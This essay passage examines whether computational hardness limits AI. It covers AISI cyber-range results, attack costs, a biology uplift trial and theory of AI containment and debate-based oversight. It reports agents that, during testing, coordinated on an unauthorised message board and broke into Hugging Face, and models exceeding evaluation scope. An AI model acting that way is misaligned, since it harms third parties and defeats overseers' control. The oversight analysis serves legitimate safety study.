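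Unlike The Last Ones, AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route for the attacker to find, as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) explains. The AI starts without a login and has to obtain an administrator's credential for the company's research network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt. The table includes the run counts for Zero Energy from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

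| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
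| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

These samples are small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 12 out of 12 is compatible with a rate as low as 74%. But chance doesn't explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol was also a strong model, with the best result on The Last Ones in the tests covered by The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

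According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company. It had automatic protection on each computer, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off an important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start. The network was small, with no cloud services and no employees.

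Many real networks are weaker in other ways, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. Haigh also said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British companies' networks unaided.

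Results on real software are more mixed. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges using real systems. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in one generation, but Astra still failed most of the challenges.

### How far more computation helps

A model's success depends partly on how long it can keep trying. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured performance against the number of tokens used. They considered a model to have levelled off if its most recent progress implied that ten times as many tokens would improve performance by less than one percentage point.

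On The Last Ones, three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, probably did so because it was stuck near the beginning, and the newer version of Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. On 71 shorter hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

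The benefit of more computation depends on the task. On a software repair test, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points to the score. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from one million to ten million added about 12 points on average, although the gain varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues plot tokens on a logarithmic scale, so a steadily rising line on their charts means that each further gain multiplies the computation needed. The hardness argument relies on this kind of steeply rising difficulty, but the difficulty does little to protect a network if an attacker can buy all the computation on the chart for a few hundred dollars. Later generations of models also solved more of the hacking puzzles, succeeded more consistently and used fewer tokens on the ones they solved.

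A low score under a small token limit is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task. AISI limits its shorter tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete under that limit with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. GPT-5.5 then solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. AISI estimates that each of the six would take an expert more than eight hours.

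Extra attempts are unusually valuable in the ranges because the test shows whether the model has completed the task, and failed attempts have no consequences. A real attacker can usually also tell whether a break-in has worked, but in a company that watches its network, each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

### The price of an attack

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, the full token allowance on The Last Ones would cost about $230, though prices differ between models.

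Even an unreliable model can be good value at these prices. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, seven attempts cost about $1,600 and give a 92% chance of at least one success. This assumes nobody notices the first failure and closes the gap.

AISI has also tried this on a real system, testing the isolation of one of its own computing environments. AISI reports that a model used under £150 of tokens to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, but it also took staff time. Having models analyse source code took the most human time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise. An attacker without such engineers might waste a lot of effort on false leads.

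Prices are also falling. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better hardware and algorithms make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper to run each year. The prices customers pay to reach a given test score have fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one study they cite and 13 a year in another. The table applies these rates to the $168 attack, a $10 million effort like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, and a $1 billion effort.

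| Yearly fall in price | $168 attack after two years | Years until a $10 million effort costs $1,000 | Years until a $1 billion effort costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | $10.50 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 5-fold | $6.70 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 10-fold | $1.70 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 13-fold | $1.00 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

If these trends continue, an ability that only a few governments and companies can afford becomes available to almost anyone within about a decade. The faster rates are less certain to continue, because they partly reflect price competition, which can't go on for ever. An attacker who waits ten years for a cheap attack will face defenders who have had ten years to use the same technology, so the victims are likely to be organisations that haven't kept up. Genewein and colleagues make a similar exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where an old model may not be enough.

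Besides the cost, an attacker faces the obstacle that a company running a model can refuse to help or close the attacker's account. The company can't do either with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra in 2027.

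### Two intrusions

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

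Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. Neither the aim nor the timescale suggests that the agents had to solve a hard mathematical problem. They were trying to learn how one scoring program works, and three days is far too short to find the key to a modern cipher by trial and error. Having hundreds of agents helped because they could share what they learned.

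A smaller case followed in AISI's own tests. OpenAI says AISI identified 19 events in which models exceeded the permitted scope of an evaluation that began on 25 July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

The second intrusion hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. On 27 November, the department announced that its online services were disrupted. Three days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Regular payments continued, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data. Some services were still offline a week later.

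The government has not named the attackers or the AI tools they used, so it isn't clear how much AI contributed. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but didn't let attackers do anything that ordinary attackers couldn't. If the attack on the department fits this pattern, it didn't require a mathematical breakthrough, since people were already exploiting the same kinds of weakness without one.

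### Where hardness does protect

Encryption is the clearest case in which computational hardness stops an attacker. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher, can use a 128-bit key, which has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

The falling price of AI makes little difference to this search, because a more efficient language model doesn't try keys any faster. Only better hardware does, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would be 74 years before the machine could try every key within a year. A defender can respond by switching to a 256-bit key, which adds about 40% to the work of encrypting a message but makes trying every key take 2¹²⁸ times as long.

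The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't weaken this protection either. A cipher's key has a fixed length, and an attacker could write the search for it as a formula with perhaps tens of thousands of variables. A formula of that size is far too small for the new algorithms to run faster than older methods.

A new mathematical attack on a particular cipher would be much more serious, because it could make searching for the key unnecessary. In 2022, for example, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a scheme intended to resist quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core. Other researchers had been studying the idea behind it for 11 years.

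No AI system is publicly known to have done this to a cipher in standard use, but security agencies have become more worried. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency described discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence agency, also listed attacks on cryptography among the risks her agency was tracking. In the statements CBS News reported, neither agency named a cipher that had been broken. Still, after the apparent disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a cipher's long survival is weaker evidence of its security than it used to be.

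Attackers currently have easier ways to get around encryption than breaking the mathematics behind it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug made public in 2014 in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The bug let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include secret keys, even though the cipher itself was sound.

AI systems have become good at finding bugs of this sort. In 2024, Google's AI-assisted testing found a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. In January 2026, OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws in a single release, and the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all 12. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that most servers use, and drafted fixes for them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that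 GPT-6 Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws while being tested on known ones.

Defenders can use the same discoveries to repair their software first, as OpenSSL did. But a repair helps only after someone installs it. Haigh advises fixing weaknesses within hours instead of days, which many organisations can't yet do.

An attacker can also get around a cipher without decrypting anything, by persuading an employee to approve a login. AI systems can already be more persuasive than human experts in short text conversations.

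### Barriers made from hard problems

Cryptography shows that barriers built from hard problems, as Adams proposes, can work. For example, a factory machine could reject any command without a valid digital signature. An AI without the signing key, however intelligent, would have no practical way to forge a command unless it found a flaw in the mathematics or the software.

Some barriers of this kind also protect against human mistakes. A passkey, which Haigh recommends in place of passwords, is a secret key that stays in a person's phone, computer or password manager and is used to answer a different mathematical challenge at each login. The person never sees the key, so a caller can't talk them into reading it out. A fake website can't use it either, because the passkey works only for the genuine site's address.

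But a hard problem has to be hard in the cases that the barrier uses. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher built on a close relative of Adams's example of packing a bag with the most valuable items. Both problems are NP-hard, but the legitimate receiver had to be able to decrypt messages, so the cipher used easy cases disguised as hard ones. In 1982, Adi Shamir broke the cipher by finding a way through the disguise, without making the general problem any easier.

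Relying on naturally occurring hard problems to contain AIs is risky, because nobody chose those problems to be hard on typical inputs.

A stronger objection is that a cryptographic barrier stops only those who don't have the key. An AI that answers a company's email must be able to read it, and one that repairs its servers needs permission to change them. Encryption can't prevent the AI from misusing access it needs for its work. Preventing that misuse is a separate problem, and it requires someone to decide which actions to permit and to check what the AI does.

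Zero Energy also shows how much security depends on the system around the cipher. Its internal traffic was signed or encrypted, but the Astra models still got the administrator's credential in every completed run. A run that cost $168 can't have searched any noticeable fraction of 2¹²⁸ keys, so the models must have got in some other way. Adams's proposal is good advice for building parts of a secure system, but a system can still be insecure when some of its parts are secure.

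### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons differ because an attacker needs more than information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that resembled some of the work of producing a virus.

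Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so the difference means very little. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was on a task where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, which could still be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

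The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. If AI had doubled the true completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the increase with the usual statistical test. The models also date from mid-2025, and later ones may give better instructions or diagnose mistakes from photographs more accurately.

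Few people in either group finished, even though the tasks didn't require solving an intractable problem. Published methods already exist for the tasks, so what held people back was probably a lack of manual skill and practice, and the time that experiments take. A model with much more computing power could explain a procedure more clearly, but it couldn't make cells grow faster or give a beginner manual skill. These limits offer less protection against a group that already employs trained biologists, who have much of the practical skill that the novices lacked. The trial didn't test how much AI would help such a group.

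## Whether the same limits bind those who oversee AI

People who oversee an AI system have limited computation too. They may want to know what a program will do before they run it, or whether a thousand-page plan contains a dangerous step. Adams hopes that hard problems will limit what AI systems can do, but other researchers use theorems about computation to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence.

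### The containment theorem

The best-known argument of this kind is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which became a journal article in 2021. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it whenever its actions would harm people and lets it act otherwise. The strategy therefore has to determine whether running a program on a given input will harm anyone. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every program, using Turing's result that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop:

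1. Suppose that an algorithm called Harm gives the right answer for every program and input.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then carries out a command that harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful command only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. Asking Harm about the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
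5. No algorithm can reveal this for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is correct, and the problem extends beyond harm to other behavior. Under Rice's theorem of 1953, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can always determine which do.

But a question that is undecidable over all programs can be easy for a particular one. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is provably harmless. To apply their theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate every Turing machine and that its programming language includes a harmful command. Neither assumption means that the superintelligence will ever use the command. Their proof treats T as harmless whatever it computes, because T runs in isolation. So even a universal machine can be provably harmless if it has no way to affect anyone.

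An overseer also doesn't need to recognize every harmless program. A control program that blocks everything it can't prove safe will block some harmless programs, which fails the definition of containment but hurts nobody. In the example from the proof, the control program could let T run and block the harmful command if T ever stops, without predicting whether it will. This works only because the harm is a single labelled command. Real harm has no such label, since the same email could be routine or part of an attack. The lack of a label is a more serious obstacle than the halting problem.

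Another option is to build only programs that people can prove safe. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such proofs work for restricted programs, but think a superintelligence would be too general, with the state of the whole world as its input. Their objection is fair for a proof that an AI's advice will never hurt anyone, which would require a precise definition of hurt and an accurate model of the world. It is weaker for proofs about the software around the AI, such as the program that controls which files the AI can open.

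### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related result about AI systems that answer questions, including questions about whether programs are safe. They define three properties:

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- A trusted system is one that some group of people assume to be accurate.
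- A human-level system can solve every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three. Suppose a system, A, always gives some answer when asked whether a program stops. Someone writes a program, G, that asks A whether G stops. If A answers yes, G loops forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A yes would be wrong, so an accurate A never says yes, and G therefore stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops, but A can't tell them so.

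"Human-level" is a very demanding standard here, because missing a single case disqualifies a system that solves all the others. People can fail in the same way. Someone asked "Will your answer to this question be no?" can't correctly say yes or no, though an onlooker who sees them stay silent knows the answer is no. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and they don't claim that humans reason better in general. A second checker could also certify G, but someone could then write a similar program about that checker.

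The theorem has been extended to harmful behaviour. Suppose a program runs the checker on itself and does harm only if the checker approves it as harmless. An accurate checker cannot approve this program, so the program does no harm, and the overseer loses only the use of one harmless program. The theorem therefore limits how useful an accurate checker can be, but it gives no reason to think that such a checker would approve something dangerous.

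A time limit makes the halting question decidable, since the checker can run the program until the limit. But the answer may not come quickly. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program for a limit of a trillion steps. People who trust the checker can prove in a few lines that this program won't stop in time, but the checker can't reach that answer until it has itself run for almost a trillion steps.

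### Making the AI supply the proof

Overseers can avoid much of this difficulty by making someone else find the proof. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed "proof-carrying code", in which a program arrives with a proof that it will, for example, never read memory it has no permission to read. The recipient runs a small proof checker and rejects any program without a valid proof, and so never has to analyse an arbitrary program.

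Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. This is true of many NP problems, and a computer could quickly check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis if someone found one. However, a formal proof covers only what someone has stated precisely. Safety is also harder to check than a solution to an NP problem, which shows that something exists, such as a short route. A plan is usually safe only if something doesn't exist, such as a hidden flaw, and there may be no short proof of that. A critic can help by looking for flaws, since finding one is enough to refute the claim that there are none.

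### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to critique each other. Two systems, Alice and Bob, answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might suggest Alaska and Bob might suggest Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters consider decisive.

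To see what debate could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a judge that runs in polynomial time and assumed that both debaters play perfectly.

| What the judge receives | When the answer is yes | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| only the question | the judge can work it out | P |
| evidence from Alice | some evidence passes the judge's check | NP |
| evidence from Alice and an objection from Bob | some evidence survives every objection | a class that contains NP and is probably larger |
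| a polynomial number of statements from each | Alice can win whatever Bob says | PSPACE |

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims 169. She then has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true counts are 95 and 73, but hers must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong count, Alice splits that range in half and gives a count for each half, and they repeat the process. After about ten rounds the range contains one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For numbers of up to 400 bits, the debate takes only about 400 rounds.

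The debaters have a much harder job. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10⁶⁰ steps for 400-bit numbers. If Bob can't do the count, he doesn't know which half contains the lie, and the judge can't help him. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". Their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say experiments must show where this is true.

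Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, which an honest player and a liar took turns revealing. The judge identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were chosen at random, while the honest player won 88.9% of debates. That fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false answer in advance. The results are encouraging for a judge who sees less than the debaters, but they are weak evidence about a judge who can't follow the debaters' reasoning.

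Later work shows that the judge may have to read very little. Suppose the question is what a circuit with a billion gates will output. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the 30-bit address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, the gate's value and its two inputs, which total 33 bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every problem debate can efficiently settle, the number of bits the judge reads needs to grow only logarithmically with the size of the question. But the theorem still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

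### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest system can win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computation. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a human judges that step. If every step is right, Bob can't find a wrong one, even with unlimited computation. If a step is wrong, an honest Bob can find it by checking each step, which takes about as long as the original work.

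This requires an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. The debaters must also accurately predict what people would say about each step. When human judgements vary, the final answer must not be too sensitive to them. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she expects 75% of people to consider it flawed. If Bob challenges her, human raters judge the study, and Alice loses if the share who consider it flawed isn't close enough to 75%.

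The number of ratings grows only with K, a measure of the answer's sensitivity, and not with the length of the review. At K = 1, changing the probability of a yes by one percentage point for every judgement changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point. Even at this value, the published protocol would need about 20 million ratings for the one disputed step, because it has to detect errors of a sixth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version in Lean with different constants. A practical version would probably have to offer a weaker guarantee.

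Writing out every step is also impractical for very long arguments. Debaters can instead split a claim into parts and examine only one of them, as in the prime-counting debate, but a liar can exploit this. Suppose Alice insists that a number is prime when it is the product of two large secret primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

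*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so that he doesn't have to find the flaw. He gives a probability for each claim, and Alice has to pick one and bet that his estimate is too high or too low. In the factoring example, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, betting that his estimate is too low gains her 0.1 nine times in ten and loses her 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average.

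An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all the claims she makes and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't cause a large error in the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion wrong at most 40% of the time. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its supporting claims to be true, a 10% chance of error in each could make it wrong every time. Alice will lose with an argument like that, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims, which often need every supporting claim to be true, and debate for the rest.

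Rejecting unstable arguments is the safe choice, because an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average without the stability condition. The guarantee is about average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proven bound on Bob's computation is also steep. It includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is about a billion for ten claims, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few parts at a time. And although the theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, the procedure in the proof can't produce one in practice because it needs the right answers. Ordinary training would have to find him. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and fixed.)

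### Who has to solve the general case

Debate needs two systems of similar ability, at least one of which tells the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi consider this unrealistic, and in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) they design methods for checking a single AI. One method works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The overseer can then check a random sample of those judgements. If at least 1% of them would have to be wrong to change the result, 500 random checks will miss errors on that scale less than 1% of the time.

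Citing earlier work, Chen and colleagues report that no method of this kind works for every computation that relies on human judgement or another black box. If the result depends on every answer, the overseer has to check every answer. Sabotage can be like this, since one bad line in a million may make a program dangerous. Checking 500 random lines would find it only about once in 2,000 attempts. A debate could do much better, but only if the opposing system finds the line and reports it. Cryptographic results also limit what outside filters or inspection of a model can guarantee.

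A computational limit works against whichever side has to solve the general case. Overseers are in that position when they promise to judge every program correctly, or have to find every serious flaw in existing software. The limit favours them if they can reject any program that comes without a proof of safety, just as it favours people who choose their own encryption keys. But they then have to do without useful systems that nobody can prove safe, and rejecting those systems offers little protection if someone else runs them anyway.
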